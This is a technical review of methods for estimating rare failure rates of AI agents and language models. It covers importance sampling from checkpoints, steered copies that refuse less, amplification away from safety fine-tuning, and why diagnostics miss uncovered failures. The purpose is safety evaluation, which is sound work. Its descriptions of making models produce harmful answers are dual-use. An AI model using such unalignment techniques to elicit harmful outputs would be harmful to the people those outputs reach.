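| Simulator, robot body or definition of failure | Invalid without further corrections | Requires rerunning the old version under the new conditions |

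If a car gains a second camera, its old logs don't show what that camera would have seen. A simulator could render the missing images if it stored the full state of each run, but a log from a real road usually can't supply them. If the action interface changes from steering angles to a path for the next five seconds, the new version gives no probability to the old actions. A new scaffold can change both the inputs and the available actions, for example by adding a search tool and inserting its results into the prompt.

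Safety filters need particular care because they may replace an agent's action with a safer one. Zhou and colleagues recommend logging the proposed and executed actions separately, since frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy. Reweighting requires the proposed action because the agent assigned a probability to that action. If the filter itself has changed, the same proposal can lead to a different movement, so the environment terms no longer cancel.

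Paired retesting still works after most of these changes because it compares only verdicts. But the bigger the change, the less likely the two versions are to fail in the same scenarios, and the less testing it saves. If the definition of failure has changed, the tester may be able to reclassify the old runs from their recordings. If the robot has a new body or the simulator has new physics, the old failure rate no longer applies, and the tester needs a new baseline before adding any differences to it.

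## Language-model checkpoints as proposals for one another

Language models suit reweighting unusually well. They choose each token at random, and anyone with access to a model's weights can calculate the exact probability of every choice. Developers also keep many versions of a model, and some fail far more often than the released one. A tester can therefore generate new texts with a failure-prone version and reweight them to estimate how often the released model, the target, would fail.

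For each token in a text y, the tester divides the target's probability of that token by the proposal's. The weight of y is the product of these ratios, as with recorded runs. The weighted failures are used to estimate the failure probability p for a single fixed prompt. To cover a distribution of prompts, the tester draws prompts from it and averages the estimates.

Long outputs are a problem because the weights become more uneven with every token, as they do in the recorded runs of any agent. A language model can also fail in many ways, and if a version that fails often doesn't fail in the same ways as the target, the estimate will usually be too low.

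### Sampling from a modified copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much a few samples can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it sampled 10,000 answers per request.

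The proposal is a copy of the target model with its internal activations shifted so that it refuses less often. Two adjustments keep the sampling distribution close to the target's. With mixing, each token comes from the target's distribution with probability a and from the copy's otherwise, so the ratio of the target's probability to the sampling probability can't exceed 1/a for any token. With switching, the target writes everything after the first few tokens, so all later ratios equal 1. An answer's weight is the product of its token ratios. If a is 0.5 and the switch comes after 10 tokens, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰ = 1,024, however long the answer is. Switching probably works best when the opening words determine whether the model helps or refuses, and it would help less with a mistake that arises pages later.

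The tester still has to choose the strength of the shift, the mixing probability and the switching point. Angell and colleagues generated pilot answers with random settings and applied the cross-entropy method to the harmful ones. They fitted these three settings instead of the parameters of a Gaussian. They did this on a tenth of the requests and used the resulting settings for all the others.

The method matched plain Monte Carlo with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. With 500 answers, plain Monte Carlo would have only a 5% chance of finding even one failure at that probability. However, the reference values for such low probabilities are weak because they come from 10,000 plain Monte Carlo answers per request, which yield one failure on average when p = 0.0001. The comparison also left out requests with no failures among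 those 10,000 answers, so the remaining reference values would average about 0.00016 for requests with a true p of 0.0001. They are therefore too unreliable to check whether an estimate is accurate to within, say, 50%.

An estimate for one prompt may also not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, and rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest. If a share F of prompts has a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.999 and n = 1,000, that is 63%. Their worst-case predictions were close to the observed values, which suggests that efficient estimates for single prompts can be used to estimate risk across a whole population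 of prompts.

Other language models judged the answers, and they make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, its false alarms are as common as real failures when p = 0.0001. No sampling method corrects this, because reweighting estimates how often the judge flags an answer, including false alarms.

### Training a proposal for much rarer events

Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the behaviour to build the copy and pilot failures to tune it, which are hard to get when p is one in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026) instead trains a copy of the target's weights. Training rewards a score related to the failure and penalizes the copy for departing from the target's token probabilities. The penalty increases when the observed importance weights become too uneven.

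The paper's formula for the variance shows why the objective needs both parts. Let r be the share of the proposal's texts that fail, and let χ² measure how far its mix of failures differs from the target's. With N texts, the squared relative error is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

If half the texts fail and the mix is exactly right (χ² = 0), 100 texts give a 10% error. If χ² is 9, the tester needs 1,900 texts for the same error, and still needs 900 if every text fails. The tester cannot prove from the observed weights that χ² is small, because they don't include any kind of failure that the proposal never produced.

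The test set contains 319 events, most of which only require a chosen token to appear somewhere in the text. These events have little to do with safety, but the researchers could measure their probabilities accurately without waiting for them to happen. At each step of an ordinary run, the model gives the chosen token a probability, even if another token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. If the token has a 2 in 10 billion chance at each of 50 steps, a single text gives an estimate of one in 100 million. Counting occurrences instead would take about 100 billion texts to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

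For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the researchers asked how many 50-token texts were needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. With GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters), the trained proposal needed about 1,100 texts and plain Monte Carlo about 92 million. Training used another 38,400 texts per event, so the reduction in computing time was smaller, about 950-fold. For 10-token texts, it was about 1,750-fold. The average reduction stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level reported, the strictest of which required estimates within a factor of about three of the true probability.

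The method saved much less computing time when an event required three words. Including training, it reduced computing time by at most a factor of 35 when the words had to appear in a given order and 11 when any order would do. For the most common of these events (probability 0.0066), it took almost 150 times as much computing time as plain Monte Carlo. Agent failures probably resemble these combinations more than a single token. In the one-token tests, training could also directly raise the probability of the token that defined the event, but a failure such as deleting the wrong database has no such obvious score to raise.

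Results like these also depend on how researchers score an estimate of zero. *Iterative Unalignment* assigns it an infinite error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which studies random prompts with deterministic answers, proposes a penalty that stays finite at zero and can be larger for underestimates than for overestimates. In its experiments, the best method depended on the relative size of the two penalties.

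### A family of models between and beyond two checkpoints

Comparing a model before and after safety fine-tuning shows which tokens the training made less likely, and reversing that change gives a proposal in which the suppressed failures are common again. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use this method to estimate the failure rates of both checkpoints from one batch of texts.

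Let early(u) and late(u) be the probabilities that the two checkpoints give to the next token u. For any number α, the method defines a new model by

log p_α(u) = log early(u) + α[log early(u) − log late(u)] − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = −1 this is the later checkpoint, and at α = 0 it is the earlier one. Values in between interpolate, and positive values extrapolate beyond the earlier checkpoint, away from the later one. No further training is necessary, but generating each token takes a pass through both checkpoints.

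Suppose an answer is one token, which is either safe or a failure. The later checkpoint fails 0.1% of the time and the earlier one 1%. Each unit of α multiplies the odds of failure by about 10, so the failure rate rises from 1% at α = 0 to 9.3% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

In the paper's main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Measuring the two checkpoints directly took more than 350,000 programs. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 programs failed.

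### Choosing where to measure without checking any answers

Failures remain rare if α is too low, but if it is too high, nearly every answer fails and one can no longer see how the failure rate depends on α. Finding a suitable value by trial and error would use up labels (verdicts from a test program, a judge or a human reviewer).

Reichherzer and colleagues instead measure how far each amplified model has moved from the earlier checkpoint. This distance, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[p_α(y)/early(y)] over texts y from the amplified model. It depends only on token probabilities, so a scan over α needs no labels.

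To turn D into a rough failure rate, they treat every text as simply a pass or a failure. If the failure rate is q at the earlier checkpoint and P in the amplified model, then

D = P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − q)].

When every text fails, P = 1 and D = −log q. If the measured distance levels off at 9.2, the formula gives q = 0.0001, and a distance of 0.6 at a lower α means P is about 10%.

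These only help locate the range of α where the logarithm of the failure rate rises linearly. They are not usable as estimates of the failure rate itself, because changes in wording also add to D. The standard algorithm looks for three neighbouring intervals of α with nearly equal slopes and takes the upper end of the highest such stretch. In the secret-token example, this gave α = 4.5, the top of the range the researchers had picked by hand using labels.

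### Two estimates from one batch

The tester now generates a fresh batch at the chosen α and labels it. To extrapolate from there to the two checkpoints, the tester needs the slope of the log failure rate as well as the rate itself. The failures in the batch supply both. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing texts, so

d log P/dα = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] × d log p_α(y)/dα.

The first factor is the probability of text y given that the text fails. The slope is therefore the average, over failing texts, of how quickly each text's log-probability changes with α. Reichherzer and colleagues call that rate of change the text's score. Writing d(u) for log early(u) − log late(u), the score is

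Σ over the tokens of y: d(actual token) − average of d over all possible tokens,

with the average taken under p_α. The passes that generated the text already contain all these quantities.

If there are m failures in n texts, the average score is s, and the distance from the chosen α to a checkpoint is Δ, then the extrapolated estimate is (m/n) × exp(−Δs). Exact calculations for the one-token example give the following results.

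| α | Failure rate | Slope of its logarithm | Extrapolated rate for the later checkpoint (true value 0.10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.29 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 2.10 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 51% | 1.14 | 1.7% |

At α = 2 the failure rate has begun to level off, so a line with the slope at that point is too flat, and the extrapolated rate is 17 times too high.

Small errors in the slope matter over long distances. The later checkpoint is 5.5 away from α = 4.5, so an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7. If the slope changes by 0.1 per unit of α over that distance, a straight-line estimate is off by a factor of 4.5. The failures in the batch show the curvature only at the chosen α.

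The same batch also gives an ordinary importance-sampling estimate for each checkpoint, with the amplified model as the proposal. This estimate doesn't depend on a straight-line relationship, and in the one-token example it is unbiased for any α. But it can only count the kinds of failure that the amplified model produced. The extrapolated estimate is the method's main result, and the importance-sampling estimate is a check.

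### Results on 41 targets

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the estimates with direct counts for 41 targets, each a checkpoint with a fixed prompt. Twenty-nine targets involved a single line of code, and 12 involved a complete function from CWEval, a benchmark that runs functional and security tests on generated programs. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 targets, including some with failure rates below 0.0001.

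The table compares the method's two estimates with an alternative based on Angell and colleagues' selection rule. The alternative uses labelled pilot texts to choose an α for each target, then reweights a batch of 1,024 texts. Typical error is the median factor by which an estimate was above or below the direct count.

| Method | Typical error, single lines | Typical error, functions | Programs labelled | Programs generated |
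|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.39 | 21,500 | 69,200 |
| Reweighting the same batch | 1.35 | 1.30 | 21,500 | 69,200 |
| Reweighting, α chosen with labels | 1.19 | 1.42 | 76,800 | 76,800 |

The unlabelled scan needed 72% fewer labels than the labelled pilot, but only 10% fewer generated programs. That saves a lot of work if a human reviews each program, but little if an automatic test takes less time than generating the program.

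The two estimates also respond differently to the choice of α. In a separate experiment on 35 targets, only 6 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three after α was raised by 1, while all 35 reweighted estimates were still within that range after it was raised by 2. When α was raised by 3, one reweighted estimate was 283 times too low. A single text had supplied 99% of that target's estimate when α was raised by 2, and it did not occur in the new batch, even though failures were common.

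The 41 targets leave out some difficult cases. Each target had at least five failures in its direct count, so the results don't cover rarer failures. The method also gave no estimate for one pair of checkpoints, because 698 of the 1,024 amplified programs failed. Extrapolation would have overestimated the pair's two failure rates by factors of 11 and 71. The researchers added the rule excluding such batches after measuring one of the pair's reference rates, so the pair is not an independent test of the rule.

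### When the amplified model fails in other ways

For the 12 function targets, Reichherzer and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of failing programs in the direct count that also appeared among the amplified failures. Two programs count as the same only if they match line by line, ignoring indentation and blank lines. The last three columns of the table show each estimate divided by the direct count, so a value of 1 means the two are equal.

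| Task and checkpoint | Direct failure rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting the same batch | Reweighting, α chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 0.00012 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| File loading, later (step 8) | 0.00010 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| File loading, later (step 9) | 0.00008 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Login tokens, later | 0.0011 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
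| Login tokens, earlier | 0.014 | 82% | 1.11 | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| Encryption, earlier | 0.0039 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Key size, later | 0.00009 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| File loading, earlier | 0.0043 | 96% | 1.47 | 1.37 | 1.22 |
| Text patterns, later | 0.00019 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| Text patterns, earlier | 0.029 | 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Key size, earlier | 0.0072 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
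| File loading, earlier (second fine-tune) | 0.0081 | 100% | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Where coverage was at least 90%, one of the reweighted estimates was always the closest. Where it was lower, extrapolation always was.

Reweighting can fail badly without its error bars reflecting the problem, as it did on the encryption task. The later checkpoint failed 21 times in 175,104 programs. The amplified batch contained 309 failures, but none of those 21 programs was among them. The reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the true rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the programs they had, so it could not account for failures absent from the batch.

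Extrapolation was only 31% too high for this target, probably because two errors nearly cancelled. The reweighted estimate suggests that the kinds of failure in the batch occur about 1.6 times per million programs at the later checkpoint. Extrapolation from the same 309 failures gave about 160 per million, so it seems to have overestimated the rate of those failures about a hundredfold. The excess happened to be close to the rate of the failures it missed. The result for the earlier checkpoint supports this explanation. Coverage there was 90%, and the same line gave a rate five times too high, as expected from a slope measured where 30% of programs already fail.

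File loading shows why the remaining failures can differ from the amplified ones. Fine-tuning trained the model to read files with a safe function. In all 13 failures counted directly at the two later checkpoints, the model used that function but didn't catch one of the errors it can raise, so its code failed the benchmark's security test without any unsafe loading. Reversing the fine-tuning brings back the unsafe function, and the rate at which that failure disappears is a poor guide to how often the model fails to catch an error. The extrapolated estimate was nearly right at step 8 but eight times too low at step 9.

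A tester would not know the coverage, because measuring it requires the direct count that the method is meant to avoid. The gap between the two estimates gives some warning. They differed by a factor of 100 for the later encryption checkpoint, but by only a factor of three for file loading at step 9, where both were far too low.

### Fitting a line through several labelled batches

An earlier method obtains the slope by measuring the failure rate at several values of α. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, May 2026) interpolates between Qwen 3 4B and a less safe variant, and fits a line to the logarithm of the failure rate. The method needed a thirtieth as many runs as plain sampling to estimate how often the model showed rare harmful behaviours.

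Both methods assume the line stays straight all the way to the target, so both can miss a kind of failure that appears only there. To find the line, Pernice and Aranguri label texts at several levels, so their data can reveal a bend within that range. Reichherzer and colleagues label texts at one level and use the unlabelled scan to judge whether the line is straight around that level.

With a fixed number of labels, the single batch gives a more precise slope. Suppose 12% of texts fail at the highest of four levels, and the rate falls by a factor of 2.2 at each step down. With 256 texts per level, the tester would see about 31, 14, 6 and 3 failures, so chance would strongly affect the lower end of the line. Putting all 1,024 texts at the highest level would yield about 123 failures, each with a score that helps determine the slope. Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two approaches on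 32 targets with the same number of labels. The typical error was a factor of 2.11 for the fitted line and 1.35 for the single batch. They placed the four levels using their own scan, so the comparison does not test Pernice and Aranguri's full procedure.

### Estimating with the target model alone

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the target model to generate many texts in parallel, without a second model. Every few tokens, the method pauses to drop some partial texts and copy others. Like the stepwise methods for simulators, it concentrates sampling on runs that are moving toward failure, but it has no threshold that excludes the other runs.

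Suppose the tester starts 1,000 texts, each with a weight of 0.001. At the first pause, 990 look harmless and 10 look suspicious. The tester draws 500 texts from each group at random, with replacement, and continues them. Each group keeps its total weight, so each harmless text now has a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198 and each suspicious text has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. The final estimate is the total weight of the texts that fail. It is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, because resampling never changes a group's total weight.

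Poor grouping increases the variance. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story with probability 0.0000124 after one prompt. For the same accuracy, random groups required more than five times as many texts as plain Monte Carlo, and groups based on a toxicity score required 2.6 times as many. The score provides little information about the first few words of a story. Using the model's internal activations to form groups early in the story and the score later worked better, but the best version in the comparison still needed about half as many texts as plain Monte Carlo.

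The same test included their implementation of Angell and colleagues' method. Its estimates varied more than plain Monte Carlo estimates would have with the same number of texts, whereas in the original study the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer texts than plain Monte Carlo. This shows that the improvement may not carry over to a new task, but it doesn't contradict the original result, because the model and the kind of failure were different.

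Weighted ensemble sampling has a clear advantage if the definition of failure later becomes broader, because every text comes from the target model and the old weights remain valid for any definition. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the texts, which raised the true failure rate from 0.000044 to 0.00029. The reused weighted ensemble texts gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate when the early groups came from the model's activations. Texts from a proposal built for the original threshold gave an estimate 58% too low, because the proposal had concentrated on the more extreme stories.

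### Long agent runs with tools

None of these experiments involved an agent using tools over a long task. *Iterative Unalignment* used texts of at most 50 tokens, and Reichherzer and colleagues capped their programs at 256 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Reichherzer and colleagues' formulas also apply when prompts vary, but they tested only fixed prompts and one base model.

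The estimators extend to agents in principle. Angell and colleagues give the weight for a conversation with a simulated user, and it includes only the model's own tokens because the user's replies cancel. A tool's responses would cancel too, as the environment's responses do for recorded runs. But an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens before it fails, and the weight includes a ratio for each one. Switching back to the target after a few steps would limit the number of ratios, but it would help only if those steps had already made the failure more likely.

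A less safe version would also carry out its actions during the test. With real tools, it could cause the damage the tester wants to measure, so the test needs a sandbox whose tools respond realistically. Checking the estimate would be even harder. Reichherzer and colleagues needed 175,104 short programs to find the 21 failures that exposed the error in the encryption task. An equivalent check of an agent that fails at the same rate would take about as many complete runs.

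## What happens when the cheap source misses failures

In the encryption task, the importance-sampling estimate was far too low because the proposal had missed the target's usual failures. The estimator is still unbiased, but that only means its estimates would average to the true value over infinitely many tests, and a tester runs only one.

Cheap sources often miss failures. In the paired driving tests, the cheap simulators had a recall of at most 25%, and old logs miss many of a retrained agent's failures.

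### Zero probability and almost zero probability

Uesato and colleagues and Chakroborty and colleagues give essentially the same exact condition for an unbiased estimate: q(x) must be positive wherever π(x)·c̄(x) is positive, where π is the nominal density and c̄(x) is the agent's chance of failure in scenario x. The proposal may leave out scenarios that never occur and scenarios in which the agent can't fail. If it leaves out any others, the estimate's average is

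p − (nominal probability of the failures where q = 0),

and more runs only bring the estimate closer to that wrong value.

A tester can create such gaps without noticing. Drawing only from the cheap simulator's failures sets q to zero everywhere else. A failure predictor that rounds small values down to zero also creates gaps, as does a language-model proposal that samples only from the 50 most likely tokens when the target samples from all of them. These gaps are fairly easy to prevent by making q positive everywhere.

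The harder problem is a practical bias, which arises when q is positive but so small that a sample of feasible size almost never includes the missed failures. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a case simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose the only input is a side wind that follows a standard normal distribution, and a car leaves its lane if the wind exceeds 4.42 in either direction, so p = 0.00001. The cheap simulator reproduces only the failures above 4.42, so the tester draws winds from a normal distribution centred on 4.42.

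A thousand runs then give an estimate of about 0.000005, half the true value, with a measured relative error of about 7%. Each draw has about a one in two billion billion chance of failing on the left, and one that did would have a weight of at least 5 trillion. The true variance is about 15 trillion times that of plain Monte Carlo, but the measured error doesn't reflect this because the sample contains no failures on the left. If the car left its lane on the left at 3.5 instead of 4.42, the estimate would be nearly 50 times too low, and the measured error would still be 7%.

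*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), the extended version of the paper, proves that this becomes the normal outcome as failures get rarer. Unless the number of runs grows exponentially with the failure threshold, the estimate settles near the probability of the covered side, with a small measured error.

### A proposal with a share of nominal draws

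The usual protection is a defensive mixture, which draws a share e of its samples from the nominal distribution. Suppose the rest come from the cheap source's failure set, in proportion to their nominal probability. If p_L is the nominal probability of that set, a failure inside it has a weight of about p_L/(1 − e), and a failure outside it has a weight of 1/e.

The variance depends on the average squared result. Each group of failures contributes its nominal probability times its weight. If recall is r, the average squared result is

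r·p·p_L/(1 − e) + (1 − r)·p/e.

Dividing by p² and using precision = r·p/p_L gives the relative second moment:

r²/(precision × (1 − e)) + (1 − r)/(e·p).

The relative error is the square root of (m − 1)/n, where m is the relative second moment and n is the number of runs. For plain Monte Carlo, m is 1/p, where p is the failure probability.

Let p = 0.00001, r = 0.9, e = 0.1 and precision = 0.2. The first term is 4.5, and the second is 0.1/(0.1 × 0.00001) = 100,000, the same value as for plain Monte Carlo. By this measure, a cheap source that catches 90% of the failure probability does not reduce the number of runs needed, and a 10% error still takes 10 million runs.

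In a test of 1,000 runs, about 180 fail, each with a weight of 0.00005, so the estimate is usually about 180 × 0.00005/1,000 = 0.000009, slightly below the correct 0.00001. The chance that any of the 1,000 runs hits a missed failure is one in 10,000. If one does, its weight of 10 adds 0.01 to the estimate, which is then about a thousand times too high. The average over many such tests is correct only because it includes these rare high results. A tester who discards one as an outlier loses the only evidence of the missed region.

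The table repeats the calculation for other values of recall.

| Recall | Typical estimate from 1,000 runs | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the runs include a missed failure | Runs for a true 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00p | 0.87p to 1.13p | – | 460 |
| 0.99 | 0.99p | 0.86p to 1.12p | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million |
| 0.9 | 0.90p | 0.78p to 1.02p | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million |
| 0.5 | 0.50p | 0.43p to 0.57p | 1 in 2,000 | 50 million |

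With a recall of 0.9, the interval from 1,000 runs is wide enough to include p. After 10,000 runs it typically extends only from 0.86p to 0.94p, which excludes p, so a moderate increase in testing makes the interval more misleading.

### Why the usual diagnostics don't help

Testers have several ways to check whether importance sampling is working. The table shows these checks for the same 1,000-run test at recalls of 1 and 0.5.

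| Typical result after 1,000 runs | Recall 1 | Recall 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| Failures | 180 | 180 |
| Measured relative error | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Effective sample size of the failing runs | 180 | 180 |
| Effective sample size of all runs | 100 | 100 |
| Average weight (should be 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Bootstrap interval, relative to the estimate | ±13% | ±13% |
| Spread of estimates if the test is repeated | 6.7% | 6.7% |

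Only the estimate differs between the two cases, and the tester doesn't know the correct value. Every other figure depends on how the proposal samples the failures it covers, which is the same in both.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that a tester who waits for the measured variance to fall below a given tolerance is very likely to declare success within a number of runs that depends only on that tolerance. The number is the same whatever the nominal distribution, the proposal or the quantity being estimated. In the proof it is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, which is far too large to matter in practice, but Chatterjee and Diaconis add that practical examples of the check failing are easy to find. They doubt that any check based on importance-sampling estimates will work.

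Effective sample size has the same weakness because it uses only the observed weights. *Iterative Unalignment* avoids mean squared error because rare, huge errors dominate it, and a finite set of repeated estimates can miss those errors even when the true probability is known.

Bootstrap intervals are no better, because they only resample the recorded runs. Repeating the whole test adds little. With a recall of 0.5, ten repetitions have a 0.5% chance of including at least one failure that the cheap source misses. Otherwise, all ten give similar wrong estimates. Refitting the proposal each time helps only if the fits sometimes find different kinds of failure.

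Methods that use Markov chains have a similar problem. A standard check compares the variation between independent chains with the variation within each one. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves, for one common type of chain, that an inaccurate simulation has a nontrivial probability of passing this check. If every chain starts near the cheap source's failures and stays there, the chains will give similar results even if they miss failures elsewhere.

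Chatterjee and Diaconis show that importance sampling needs roughly exp(D) runs, where D is the average of log(p/q) over the target's failures. Here p is a failure's probability among all the target's failures, and q is its probability under the proposal. With far fewer runs, the estimate will probably be too low. A tester can't use this rule to choose the number of runs without knowing the missed failures, because D depends on them.

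Someone who knew D could still misuse the rule. With a recall of 0.5, the ratio is 2.8 for covered failures and a million for missed ones, so exp(D) is about 1,700 runs. But it takes about 2 million runs, on average, to produce one of the missed failures. Under the precise theorem, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates, the error bound is small only if few failures have a log ratio far above the average. Here half of them do, so the theorem does not justify using only 1,700 runs.

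### Control variates fail more visibly

With a control variate, the expensive runs still use nominal scenarios, so a failure that the cheap source misses appears as often as it would in plain Monte Carlo and has the same weight as any other failure. If the cheap source has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.2, the squared correlation is 0.1, and reaching a 10% error takes 9 million expensive runs instead of 10 million. If it misses every failure, the correction doesn't reduce the variance, and the tester still needs 10 million runs.

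In 1,000 runs of the expensive simulator, a tester using the control variate would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures, which would make it obvious that the test provides little information about p. The tester would have to check the failure count, because the estimate itself can still be positive. A tester using importance sampling would see 180 failures and get a narrow interval around half the true value.

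### Safeguards and what they cost

A small share of nominal draws prevents extreme weights and requires few extra runs. With e = 0.1 and a recall of 1, it raises the number of runs needed for a 10% error from 400 to about 460. No weight can exceed 10, so even with a useless cheap source, the test needs at most about ten times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. In the wind example, the proposal without nominal draws was trillions of times worse.

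Measuring the missed failures takes a much larger share of nominal draws. With a recall of 0.9, the best mixture uses 98% and needs about a million runs. Since e can't exceed 1, the second term of the formula is always at least (1 − r)/p, which limits the saving over plain Monte Carlo to a factor of 1/(1 − r). A thousandfold saving with a true 10% error would require a recall above 0.999.

Using half the expensive runs for plain Monte Carlo, in parallel with importance sampling, requires at most twice as many expensive runs as using only whichever method turns out to be better. It also gives an independent estimate, but a very noisy one. If importance sampling gives 0.000005 and the true value is 0.00001, 2 million plain runs would yield about 20 failures instead of the 10 expected from the importance sampling estimate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this error 84% of the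 time. With only a few thousand plain runs, there would almost certainly be no failures, and the error would go undetected.

Using several dissimilar cheap sources can catch failures that one source alone would miss. A coarse simulator runs the current agent and can show its new faults, but may not model the sensors. An earlier checkpoint in the full simulator can show sensor failures, but not faults that later training introduced. If two sources each miss 10% of the failure probability, together they miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same failures. Adding a second source requires extra cheap runs and, at worst, twice as many expensive ones.

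Failures from a second source, such as road incidents or a search, also allow a check that the standard diagnostics lack. The tester can calculate the weight each failure would have had under the proposal. A very large weight indicates a gap in coverage. If all the weights are moderate, the proposal covers the known failures but may miss others.

Another safeguard is to count near misses in the cheap source as failures, though this lowers precision. If precision falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the number of expensive runs needed for a 10% error rises from 400 to 4,900. The extra runs can be worthwhile if the missed failures lie just outside the old boundary, but they don't help with failures that look completely safe in the cheap source.

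### How many runs it takes to rule out missed failures

Suppose a tester makes N nominal runs, skipping scenarios that fail in the cheap source, and sees no failure. If the missed failures have a total probability of m, the chance of seeing no failure is about exp(−Nm). This chance falls to 5% when Nm = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the tester needs about 3/m expensive runs without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the missed probability is at most m.

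To show that a cheap source misses at most a tenth of p = 0.00001, the tester needs m = 0.000001 and about 3 million runs. With nothing skipped, 3 million nominal runs would contain about 30 failures, enough to estimate p directly with an 18% error, so the check takes almost as much testing as doing without the cheap source.

Without further assumptions, a better proposal can't avoid this limit. Suppose the scenarios are divided into 1/m groups, each with nominal probability m. The groups' probabilities under any proposal add up to 1, so at least one group has probability m or less under that proposal. If all the missed failures are in that group, N draws from the proposal are at least as likely to miss them as N nominal draws. Adjusting the proposal between runs can reduce the required number of runs by a factor of about three at most.

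Knowing where missed failures cannot occur does reduce the number of runs needed. If the tester can rule them out in all but a share u of nominal scenarios, N runs without a failure in the remaining scenarios bound the missed probability by 3u/N. For example, if missed failures can occur only when a pedestrian is near the road, which is true of 1% of scenarios, the 3 million runs fall to 30,000. This reduction comes entirely from the assumption about where missed failures can occur, so the bound is invalid if that assumption is wrong.

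### When missed failures matter little

A tester may also have reason to believe that the missed failures are only a small part of the total. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that judging an estimator by its variance is too strict in such cases. Their alternative, probabilistic efficiency, requires only that the estimate is very likely to be close to p after a moderate number of runs.

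Let p₂ be the nominal probability of the missed failures, q₂ the chance that one draw from the proposal hits them, and V the relative variance for the covered failures alone. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the relative error after N runs is no more than

√(V/(N(δ − N·q₂))) + p₂/p.

In the mixture with a recall of 0.9, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05 give a limit of 30% + 10% = 40%, even though the true variance is as high as plain Monte Carlo's. With a recall of 0.5, the limit is 80%. The guarantee requires N·q₂ to stay below δ, so the number of runs, N, can't be too large. With a recall of 0.9, the guarantee no longer holds at 500,000 runs, because the chance of a hit with a weight of 10 is no longer negligible.

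Bai and colleagues prove that a proposal aimed only at the most likely failure meets this standard under common assumptions about how the probability shrinks as failures get rarer. The region around that failure then comes to dominate p. In one test, they estimated how often small random noise in an image's 784 pixels changes the answer of a network that reads handwritten digits. In a week of computing, they found 100 failure points, each the most likely failure in its own region, and there are probably many more. Proposals that used between 1 and 41 of these points gave nearly the same estimates, which agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever it was practical to run.

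The region around the most likely failure held about 80% of the failure probability. Nearly 1% of the draws aimed at it, or about 90 in a sample of 10,000, landed in the other failure regions, so the result doesn't show that the proposal could ignore the remaining fifth. These regions were close enough for a single bell curve to cover them, but they may be too far apart for an agent that fails in unrelated ways.

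In another test, the failure regions are far apart. A ten-step random walk fails if it strays too far up or down, and both directions are equally likely. In the rarest case, the true probability was 1.9 in 10 million. With 10,000 draws, a proposal covering both directions gave 1.93 ± 0.24 in 10 million, and one covering only the upward direction gave 0.94 ± 0.06 in 10 million. The estimate that missed half the failures had the narrower interval, even relative to its size. Bai and colleagues call this weak probabilistic efficiency because the order of magnitude is right, and note that it can be enough for very small probabilities. But a regulator with a limit of 1.5 in 10 million would mistakenly approve the system based on the upward-only estimate.

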